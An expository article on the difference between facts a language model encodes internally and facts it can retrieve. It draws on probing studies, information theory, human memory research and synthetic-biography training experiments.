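# Encoded but Inaccessible and Encoded but Retrievable Knowledge in Language Models

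## Holding a fact and being able to say it

Large language models learn many facts from their training text but do not always produce them on request. For example, a model asked "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" may name the wrong band (the answer is Oasis), but name the right club when asked where Oasis played their first gig. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this pair of questions as an illustration and does not report any particular model's answers to them.

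A fact counts as encoded if some stated test can recover it from inside the model, and as retrievable if the model itself gives it in answer to ordinary questions. An encoded fact that the model fails to give is inaccessible, but only relative to the questions and settings that someone tried. Several things could explain the miss about Oasis:

- The model never learned the fact, and got the other question right by guessing. Oasis formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club, so this is not far-fetched.
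- Training left a route from the band to the club and none from the club to the band.
- The fact is there in a form that would serve both questions, but this question does not bring it up.
- The question does bring it up, somewhere in the middle of the computation, and another band's name still finishes with a higher score.
- The right name scored well, and a random draw picked a different one.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong cannot distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it holds but got wrong through random sampling. These failures call for different repairs. More training text might help with the first, but it is poorly suited to the second.

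### From question to answer

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions and partly by transforming each position on its own. The list at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how each layer changes the hidden states. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use.

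After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more table of weights. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each one and divides by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

A decoding method then selects the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a "temperature" setting has made them more even or less even (a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged). The selected token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next one.

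Suppose that after the Boardwalk question "Blur" has a logit of 12.0, "Oasis" has 11.8, and nothing else comes close. The probabilities are then about 55% and 45%. Greedy decoding will always write "Blur", and anyone who tests the model that way will conclude that it doesn't know the answer. Sampling will write "Oasis" in nearly half of all tries. Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers to each question at temperature 1 and require more than half of the gradable ones to be right. A model with these logits would pass that test about one time in four. The network encodes the fact the same way in each case, so a claim that the fact is inaccessible means little without the decoding settings.

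### Weights, prompt and hidden states

A model can also answer correctly from information that its user has just supplied. If the user pastes an encyclopedia paragraph about Oasis above the question, the model may copy the club's name from it, whether or not its training covered the subject. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. It says that models of this type hold information both in their weights and in their hidden states (the activations of their layers), and it studies only what a model retains from its input, not from its training data. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) also studies input. It gave models English text in which a list of nouns occurred twice, and tested how much detail about the first list was still available when they reached the second. Such results concern a model's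 memory of its input, but they can still be useful for studying stored facts, because the experimenter knows exactly what information went in, which is seldom true of training.

A fact stored in the weights may also be absent from the hidden states during a given query. The weights are the same whether the user asks about Oasis or cricket, but the hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text. There is no reason for them to contain anything about the Boardwalk when the question is about cricket. Even a question about the Boardwalk may produce hidden states that contain nothing about the band.

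Something similar seems to happen with memorised passages. *Beyond Memorization* (2024) reports that models can reproduce such passages in sequence but have serious trouble with random access, meaning going straight to a piece of the content without running through what precedes it. The same weakness shows up in open-domain question answering. One of the paper's two remedies is to have the model recite the passage when the question arrives, which copies it from the weights into text that the model can read like any other input. A claim that a fact is "encoded" should therefore specify where. Finding a fact in the weights does not show that a given question brings it into the hidden states, and a fact found in the hidden states may have come from the prompt.

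### Probes

Researchers commonly look for a fact in a model's hidden states with a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. They might run the model on thousands of questions, each followed by a candidate answer that is right about half the time, and save the hidden state at the end of each candidate. They then train the probe to predict from the hidden state whether the candidate is correct. The usual kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and classifies the candidate as correct if the total passes a threshold. Probe accuracy is how often the probe's predictions are right on examples it wasn't trained on. Generation accuracy is how often the model writes the right answer. High probe accuracy shows that the probe can use the information in the hidden states, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

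The two figures also come from different kinds of task. Open question answering tests recall, because the model has to produce the answer unaided. A probe that receives a candidate answer, such as "Oasis", tests recognition, because it only has to judge whether that answer is correct. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) applies the same terms to behaviour, defining recall as retrieving encoded facts without external cues and recognition as identifying the correct fact among alternatives. It tests recognition with four-option multiple-choice questions.

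Guessing raises scores much more in recognition than in generation. A random pick among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a random choice between "correct" and "incorrect" is right half the time, but a random band name is almost never Oasis. A probe that can tell right from wrong on 60% of its items and guesses at random on the rest will score 80%. If generation accuracy is 40%, the gap appears to be 40 points, but correct guesses account for half of it. Implausible wrong answers inflate the recognition score further, because one can reject a string quartet as the answer to the Boardwalk question without knowing anything about Oasis.

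### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists studying human memory faced the same ambiguity long before language models existed. If a person hears a list of words and later fails to write one down, they may have lost the memory, or they may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called a memory available if it is stored and accessible if the person can retrieve it under given conditions, and they designed an experiment to distinguish the two.

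They analysed records from 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each student heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, arranged under category names with one, two or four words to a category ("four-footed animals: cow, rat"). The students were told to remember the words but not the category names. Half the students in each class then got a booklet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got one with the category names printed in it. Both halves had heard the same lists under the same conditions, without knowing which test was coming, so any difference in their scores had to come from the conditions of recall.

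The students given category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where cued students recalled about 35 words (73.6%) and uncued students about 16, a gain of 19.8 words, or 126%. The uncued students then took a second test with the category names. Their scores rose significantly on every list but one, but stayed below those of the students who had cues from the start.

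Guessing from the category names could explain at most about four words of the 20-word difference. Someone who sees "four-footed animals" may write "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this using norms for how often people produce each word when they hear its category. The average rate was 5% to 8%, depending on the list, so even a student who guessed once for each of the 48 categories would have gotten no more than about four right.

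The category names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed, but did not help them recall more words from a category they had already reached. On lists with several words per category, students who remembered at least one word from a category remembered an average of 2.32 of its words, with or without cues. Reaching the right region of memory and retrieving an item from it appeared to be separate steps.

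The paper's use of category cues rather than recognition tests may be its most useful feature for work on probes. Earlier studies had compared recall with recognition, but the paper calls such comparisons "only partly relevant". A recognition test shows people the item, so it cannot establish that they had stored enough to produce it. A category name does not contain the word "cow", so someone who recalls "cow" after seeing the category name still has to supply the word. That is much better evidence that the whole word was in storage. Similarly, a model that writes "Oasis" after a helpful lead-in that omits the name gives stronger evidence of stored knowledge than a probe that labels "Oasis" correct when given the name.

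Recognition is not always easier than recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had made two perfect runs through the list, then tested whether they recognised the second word of each pair. They failed to recognise about 10% of the words they had just recalled. Tulving's explanation was that the first word of the pair had been a better cue than seeing the second word itself.

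Recall also varies when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list of words and tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three attempts, so a single failure is poor evidence that a memory is missing.

### On the tip of the tongue

Being sure you know a word but being unable to produce it is a familiar experience. In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill set out to induce this state. They read definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates. Students who felt that a word was about to come to them guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any similar words that came to mind. The experimenters then read out the answer.

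The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student either found the word or recognised it when the experimenters read it out. Guesses at the first letter and at the number of syllables were each right in 57% of these cases. Students trying to recall "sampan" came up with "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong". Brown and McNeill concluded that a person can recall part of a word, or its general shape, without being able to recall the whole word.

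That conclusion has not held up well. Brown and McNeill had no comparison for their 57%, because they collected no guesses from people who failed to recall a word but did not have the tip-of-the-tongue feeling. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know that a person...*, ran a modified version with 56 people and found correct partial information even among those who said they did not know the word. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, called much of the partial access illusory. As Scientific American describes their experiments, students in a tip-of-the-tongue state volunteered partial information far more often, five times as often in one case, but their guesses at sounds and syllable counts were no more likely to be right. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction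 and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, explain how earlier studies could have missed this. Most of them divided the number of correct guesses by the number of questions, which gives higher scores to people who guess more. The advantage disappears when the correct guesses are divided by the total number of guesses instead.

The basic observation still holds, because in 95 of Brown and McNeill's 233 cases the student found the missing word before the experimenters read anything out. The word must have been in memory while the student couldn't recall it.

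### Where the comparison with a network fails

Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model encodes but cannot readily produce to words on the tip of the tongue, though they say they are not suggesting that language models have human-like cognitive processes. The comparison is still loose, because Cleary and Schwartz define the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling, and a wrong answer about the Boardwalk is evidence only of a failure to recall. Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment is a better comparison because it does not rely on reports of feelings.

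Testing also changes human memory. Tulving and Pearlstone declined to analyse their second test in detail because the first might have altered what was stored. Networks are easier to test repeatedly because answering a question does not change their weights. A researcher can ask the same network a thousand versions of the Boardwalk question, and any variation in the answers must come from the prompt, the decoding or small numerical differences in the computation.

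Language models are harder to study than people in another respect. Tulving and Pearlstone played their students a tape, so they knew what the students had heard. Few people outside the company that built a model know what text it was trained on, and a lead-in that seems to retrieve a stored fact may only have made the answer easier to guess.

Finally, recognition by a probe differs from recognition by a person. A student who recognises "sampan" uses the same memory that failed to produce the word. When a probe labels "Oasis" correct, the label comes from a separate classifier that a researcher trained, and the model might reject the same answer if asked.

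## The states from absent to retrievable

Several states lie between a fact the model never learned and one it gives in answer to any ordinary question, and each leaves a different pattern of test results. Suppose a researcher has a few thousand facts like the one about Oasis and runs five tests on them:

- Ask ordinary questions in several wordings.
- Ask again with a helpful lead-in, or let the model think, meaning that it writes intermediate text before its answer.
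- Train a linear probe on the hidden states.
- Train a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, on the same hidden states.
- Look up the logit of the right answer.

The table gives the results to expect. "Chance" is the score a probe can reach by guessing or from clues in the question's wording.

| State of the fact | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe | Logit of the right answer | Ordinary questions | Lead-in or thinking |
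|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Chance | Chance | Like that of any plausible name | Wrong | Wrong |
| In the weights, but the question does not bring it up | Chance | Chance | Like that of any plausible name | Wrong | Sometimes right |
| In the hidden states, but only a nonlinear probe can read it | Above chance | Chance | Like that of any plausible name | Wrong | Sometimes right |
| Linearly decodable, but missing from the logits | Above chance | Above chance | Like that of any plausible name | Wrong | Sometimes right |
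| In the logits, but not chosen | Above chance | Above chance | High, but not reliably the highest | Wrong or inconsistent | Often right |
| Produced only with help | Any result | Any result | Any result without the help | Wrong | Right |
| Produced across ordinary phrasings | Above chance | Above chance | Highest | Right | Right |

The states are arranged this way for clarity, and real cases are messier. "Produced only with help" describes behaviour, so it overlaps with the four states above it, because a good lead-in might repair any of those failures. A fact that only a nonlinear probe can read at a middle layer may also be retrievable, because the later layers are nonlinear too and can still turn it into an answer.

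A fact's state also depends on the question, as with the two questions about Oasis. It can change partway through an answer, too. If the model starts its answer to the Boardwalk question by writing that the club was in Manchester, that sentence becomes part of its input and may help the model retrieve the right name.

If a question does not bring up a fact that the model has stored, every test of that question's hidden states gives the same result as if the fact were absent. Only a different question or a lead-in can distinguish the two cases. Calderon and colleagues therefore count a fact as encoded if the model supplies it in at least one context resembling the original source, but as known only if the model answers all of their differently worded questions about it.

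*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of information that networks do not lay out along a straight line. Recurrent networks, an older design, can encode a token's position in concentric rings. No straight cut separates an inner ring from the one around it, so a linear probe would perform poorly. But a linear probe can work on some curved layouts. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a straight cut can separate any one day from the other six.

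*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports something close to the "missing from the logits" state for a concept it tracked in a model answering medical exam questions. A trained linear probe identified the concept with over 80% accuracy. A single fixed direction was only about 59% accurate, and it did not correspond to any coherent set of words in the model's vocabulary. The paper concludes that the concept is decodable but not accessible through the model's output. The vocabulary result is better evidence for this than the accuracy figures, which both come from linear classifiers and don't involve the logits.

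Once the right answer is in the logits, whether the model chooses it depends on its margin, which is its logit minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. If the model chooses the alternative, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes the factual error as a negative margin at the readout, the step that turns the last hidden state into a chosen token.

Sampling can reveal some of these near misses. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) collects one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. If the greedy answer is wrong and at least one sample is right, it calls the error "knowledge-available", but it warns that the label describes what the decoding can reach, not whether the model knows the fact. An error can also get this label when the model is only guessing, and with enough samples it almost always will.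 If a model guesses evenly among twenty bands, each has a 5% chance of being sampled, so the right one turns up in five samples about 23% of the time and in a hundred samples more than 99% of the time.

### Why "the information is present" says too little

When a probe reads the right answers from a model's hidden states, the claim that the information is present is almost uninformative if taken literally.

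Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a property T is H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), which comes to one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information between T and a hidden state R is the amount by which knowing R reduces that uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

With the weights fixed, a hidden state R is a function of the input text S. By the data-processing inequality, R can't hold more information about a property T than S does, so the mutual information I(T; R) is at most I(T; S).

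*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, which is very likely when each state is a long list of real numbers. In principle, one could then work back from the hidden states to the sentence. The hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT.

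The same reasoning applies to stored facts. The words of the Boardwalk question determine its answer, in the sense that a big enough lookup table could map one to the other, and such a table is a legitimate predictor in information theory. The hidden states therefore carry full information about the answer whether or not the model ever learned it. This would be true even of a network with random weights, as long as it gave different questions different hidden states.

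Pimentel and colleagues also found a gap between the information a representation holds and the information a probe can extract from it. They trained the best probes they could to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's hidden states and from fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The probes extracted more information from BERT than from fastText in only five languages. In Turkish they extracted less from BERT, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the part of speech. BERT's hidden states cannot actually hold less information than fastText's vectors, because they determine which word they came from, and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited training data, and they recommend that future work focus on how easily a probe can extract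 information.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides such a measure. In its example, an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

The definition begins with a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible label y. Its penalty is −log₂ f[x](y) for the label that turns out to be right, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach with no input. The usable information is the difference:

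I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must include predictors that ignore the input, so that the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, usable information can be far less than mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points this out for properties that a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear form.

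The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Decrypting a message does not increase its mutual information with the plans it describes, but it lets an ordinary reader predict them. Xu and colleagues see the same effect in deep learning, where the features a network computes from raw pixels make an image's label easier to predict.

### A worked example: exclusive-or

Let a and b be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. The two bits together determine the label, so their mutual information with it is one bit. Without the bits, the best prediction gives each label a probability of 50% and incurs a penalty of one bit.

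Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−score)) that the label is 1. When all three coefficients are zero, it always predicts 50%. Raising w₁ increases the predicted probability in both cases where a is 1. The label is 1 in only one of them, so at first the gain and the loss cancel. The same happens with w₂ and c, so no small change lowers the average penalty. Because the average penalty is a convex function of the coefficients, no large change lowers it either. The lowest penalty is still one bit, so logistic regression extracts zero bits.

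A straight line can still classify three of the four cases correctly. The rule that predicts 1 whenever a + b is more than 0.5 is wrong only when both bits are 1. Its accuracy is 75% even though the usable information is zero, because usable information also depends on how confident the predictions are. Logistic regression is more confident further from its line, and the misclassified case is three times as far from the line as the others. With a score of 2(a + b) − 1, for example, it assigns 73% probability to the right label in three cases and 95% to the wrong label in the fourth. The average penalty is about 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for predicting 50% every time.

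A small nonlinear network solves the problem with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The quantity h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. An output layer can turn it into predictions arbitrarily close to certain, so this family extracts one bit.

A linear probe on h₁ and h₂ would also extract one bit, although the hidden units hold less total information than the inputs. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, down from 2, because they no longer show which of the two input bits was 1 when only one was. A layer of a language model can also discard information while making what remains easier to extract.

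Something similar happened with a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes trained to tell white discs from black ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which might suggest a nonlinear encoding. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained the probes to tell "my" discs from "your" discs, accuracy rose to 99%. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true, which is an exclusive-or apart from the labelling.

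Calling a fact decodable therefore means little without naming the kind of probe and the exact property it predicts. The claim also needs a baseline, since a probe may use clues in the question's wording. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the usable information in a representation beyond what a baseline provides. For a stored fact, a sensible baseline would be the same kind of probe trained on the words of the question and the candidate answer.

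### From decodable to known

Information that a linear probe can easily read may play no part in the model's answer. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that a network represents a property while it performs a task. The hidden states must bear information about the property, the network must use that information for the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the hidden states to misrepresent the property.

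A probe that succeeds on new inputs satisfies the information criterion. Harding points out that the criterion applies only to a pattern of hidden states across many inputs. The single hidden state that the Boardwalk question produces conveys nothing without a scheme for decoding it, and learning that scheme takes many examples.

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher would edit a hidden state so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, then check whether the output gets worse. The edit has to leave the other information in the state unchanged. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", and loses that preference after an edit that removes information about grammatical number. If the edit also corrupted information about the sentence's structure, the lost preference is not evidence that BERT uses number.

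Testing for misrepresentation requires an edit that corrects the hidden state. In another of Harding's hypothetical cases, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the cause, changing the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should improve the judgment. Harding does not specify which probes count as plausible stand-ins for the rest of the network, so in practice experiments can only approximate these tests.

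Awkwardly, the use criterion can imply that a network does not represent a fact that a probe can read from its hidden states. Suppose a probe can read "Oasis" but the name has no effect on the logits. Removing the name would not harm the answer, so by this criterion the network does not represent the fact for that question. It might still represent the fact for another question, such as which city the band came from. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying representation to a task because this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. For stored facts, tying representation to a task seems more like an advantage, since whether a fact is accessible also depends on the question.

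A belief is more than a representation used in one task. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require an internal mark of truth or falsehood that is accurate, coherent, uniform (roughly, the same across different subjects) and in use, meaning that it helps determine what the model writes. They treat all four requirements as matters of degree and leave open whether any language model has such a representation.

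Philosophers have long disagreed about what knowledge requires, and the choice of definition can decide whether a model has it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five definitions to language models:

- Knowledge is true belief, where the believer also accepts everything that follows and nothing that conflicts.
- Knowledge is true belief with a justification.
- Knowledge is a basic notion that nothing simpler can define. For a model, this would mean that the fact is in some internal bank of knowledge.
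- Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, which for a model would mean that only truthfulness caused the belief.
- Knowledge is belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

They tried several of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Whether the model knows the fact depends on the definition. It does not know it on the first definition, because of the contradiction. It does know it as justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, and on the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. Counting the contradiction against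 the model is a little unfair, since plenty of people who know about platypuses would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalisation.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were more willing to say that models could know things in theory.

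High probe accuracy alone does not satisfy any of these definitions, except perhaps the third if the hidden states count as a bank of knowledge. Some researchers use a weaker definition, under which a model knows a fact if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Using the terms "encoded" and "retrievable" avoids the dispute because each refers to the result of a stated test.

### Claims of absence

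Absence is the hardest state to establish because every possible test would have to fail, including those nobody has run. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls this the detection–absence asymmetry. Failing to detect knowledge shows only that the tested method could not find it in the tested cases, not that the model lacks it.

Sion's experiments, for example, tested whether a language model choosing among paths in a symbolic environment also represents the paths it did not choose. The first probe had a paired accuracy of 2.0% on 293 pairs of cases, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Since the text alone supported a better score, the probe may well have been at fault.

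A later experiment used pairs of environments that differed in which of two unchosen paths continued. Decoding accuracy was 52.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 50% expected by chance. This time the method had passed positive controls, which are tests it should pass if it works at all, so the null result is more informative. Sion still does not conclude that the representations are absent.

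The right answers within a pair are always different, so a decoder that gives two different answers at random gets both right half the time. Sion had first planned to use 25% as the chance level for getting both predictions right, which treats them as two independent coin flips.

A useful control for stored facts is a set of facts the model cannot have seen, such as events from after its training data ended. Suppose a probe classifies candidate answers with 72% accuracy for older events and 70% for these recent ones. Nearly all of its success on the older events could then come from detecting which answers sound plausible. Likewise, a lead-in that helps the model "recall" the recent events must be giving away part of the answer.

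Invented facts are a stricter control. If a researcher invents bands and clubs and pairs them at random, general knowledge can't help the model guess the pairs, and a score above chance points to a flaw in the test. Neither control is perfect, because it can be hard to tell exactly when a model's training data ended, and a model may process unfamiliar names differently from famous ones.

Invented facts can also serve as a positive control. The researcher trains the model on some of them until it can answer questions about them, then checks whether the probe or lead-in detects them. If the method works on these facts, its failure to detect a real fact is stronger evidence that the model lacks that fact, though the model may still hold it in a form the method can't detect.

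Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a particular model, layer, property and dataset, and the same is true of claims that none exist. Their survey cites Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. The models may still have been able to name some chief executives without a linear representation of that relation.

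## How training determines whether a stored fact can be extracted

Researchers get some of the best evidence on stored facts by training small networks from scratch on invented facts, which gives them full control of the training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made up 100,000 people, wrote their biographies with templates, and tested which questions about them a trained network could answer.

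### One biography or five

Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The first five are random and independent of one another, while the work city is the city of the employer's headquarters. In the basic dataset, each person has a single biography of six sentences, one per attribute, always in the same order. For example, Anya Briar Forger's biography gives her name and birth date in the first sentence and her employer, Meta Platforms, in the fifth. Her name appears only once because the later sentences call her "she".

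Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter network with the older GPT-2 design on only these biographies, going through the whole set about 540 times. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a particular task, using questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the original training data but who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions. Only an exact match counted as correct.

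Other networks went through the same procedure with more varied biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, worded differently, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, worded identically, in random orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently, in random orders | 96.6% |

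The networks with low scores had memorised their text just as well as the others. Every network predicted an attribute's tokens with well over 99% accuracy when given the biography up to that point. The low-scoring networks could also interpret the questions, since after full fine-tuning they answered almost perfectly about the people whose questions were in the fine-tuning set.

The five-biography networks trained for the same number of steps as the single-biography networks, so they saw each version of a biography about a fifth as often. Repeating a single version more times did not help. A network more than five times as large still failed after 1,350 passes.

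The first network's 9.7% is an average over six attributes, pulled up by the 33% it scored on birth date, which always comes straight after the name. The other five therefore average about 5%, even though one of them is the work city, where always answering "New York" would be right 13.7% of the time.

### What the attribute is attached to

To explain the contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained networks and probed them in two ways. In position-based probing, they fed in a biography and took the last layer's hidden state just before each of its six attributes. From each hidden state, they trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes, including those the text had not yet reached. They also trained a small adjustment to the table that turns input tokens into numbers, so the probes are only nearly linear.

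In the network with one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name. Always guessing the commonest answer would score 1.5%. At that last token, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the network with five reworded and reordered biographies, probes for all six attributes were at least 99.8% accurate at the first place, where the text had given only the person's name and the opening words of a sentence. (These figures are for the first token of each attribute.)

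The first network had apparently learned to continue a passage giving Anya's name, birth date, birth city, university and major with "Meta Platforms". Because these attributes were drawn independently, her birth and education give no clue to her employer, and a network could only connect them by memorising her biography. The link was stored in the weights, but it depended on the text that preceded the employer's name in the biography, which a question about her employer doesn't supply.

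Replacing the pronouns with full names supports this reading. With one biography per person and no rewording, the change raised the birth-city probe's accuracy at the first position from 5.9% to 52.1%. A weak probe is a less likely explanation, because training the body of the network along with the probe brought no significant gain.

In position-based probing, the network still sees the biography's own wording, which can serve as a cue. In the one-biography network, the probe read the birth month perfectly from the opening words, yet the network gave the right birth date for only a third of the test people. The probe's task was easier because it had to get only the month, but the familiar wording may also have helped.

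In query-based probing, the input is just the person's full name between a start marker and an end marker, and a linear classifier predicts each attribute from the last layer's hidden state at the end marker. Across the training sets, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks' answers. Fine-tuning could generally teach a network to state the attributes that the classifier could predict from the name.

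A probe of the first network at Anya's name would find almost no trace of her employer. Yet when the same network is given her biography up to "She had a professional role at", it almost always continues correctly. The fact is stored in the weights, but the network does not retrieve it from the name alone, so the failed probe does not show that training failed to store it.

### Questions in the training text, and other people's biographies

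Fine-tuning on questions did not make facts extractable from the one-biography network, but including the same questions in the original training worked well. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network on one biography of each person together with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Rewording the biographies made little further difference.

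Unusually, this network first learned the answers to its training questions, then memorised the biographies of the same people, and only later became able to answer questions about everyone else. The paper compares this to a student who prepares from past exam papers. Questions made up 80% of the training mixture, which is far from normal practice. For comparison, the paper notes that only 2% of the training text of Meta's Llama came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

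Varied text about some people can also make facts about others easier to extract. In another experiment, the training data included 100,000 added "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, while the original people still had one each, in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, accuracy on the original people was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The extra text had to resemble the biographies, as adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not have this effect.

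This makes the 9.7% a poor guide to current models. The internet describes many people in varied ways, so a model trained on it may well link facts to names even for someone who appears only once in its training data. The one-biography network shows that memorised facts can be inaccessible, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in practice.

### Pretrained models and real documents

More recent experiments test rewording on models that have already learned from internet text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, used 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and trained Llama 3.1 8B further on the relevant articles in several forms. Each form came to about 4 billion words:

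| Further training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study each article, such as putting its events on a timeline or linking them to information from elsewhere, and then uses these strategies to write new text. The 66.3% score comes from a version that gave the model a description of the type of test. Without that hint, the score was 63.3%. The original model scored 65.9% with the right article in its prompt.

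The ranking is consistent with the biography experiments, but these scores can't distinguish failed storage from failed retrieval. The model that trained on repeated articles may have memorised them without being able to use them, like the one-biography network, or it may never have learned many of the details. Generated questions may also have prepared the model for the style of the test.

Paraphrasing does not help in every setting. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on a mix of general text and 36 new documents. These were scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared after the models' original training data ended. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, paraphrases helped when each training step used a small batch of text. The benefit shrank as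 the batches grew, probably because a larger batch contains more unrelated text, which also keeps a model from overfitting to one wording.

Batch size may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the effect of paraphrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences and found a large benefit, while Chang and colleagues (2024) used batches of 2,048 longer sequences and found that paraphrasing made factual learning worse.

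In a test with batches of 1,024, Lee, Huang and colleagues also compared paraphrases with "auxiliary views", which explain the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter or questions and answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents before this training. Its score rose to 37.2% with repeated copies of the original documents, 37.5% with paraphrases, and 42.3% with auxiliary views alone.

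That last result depends on the test. When the model had to complete a sentence instead of choosing from a list, training on auxiliary views alone led it to give the right words a lower probability than training on repeated originals did. A mixture of paraphrases and auxiliary views did best on this task, which is closer to recall than to recognition.
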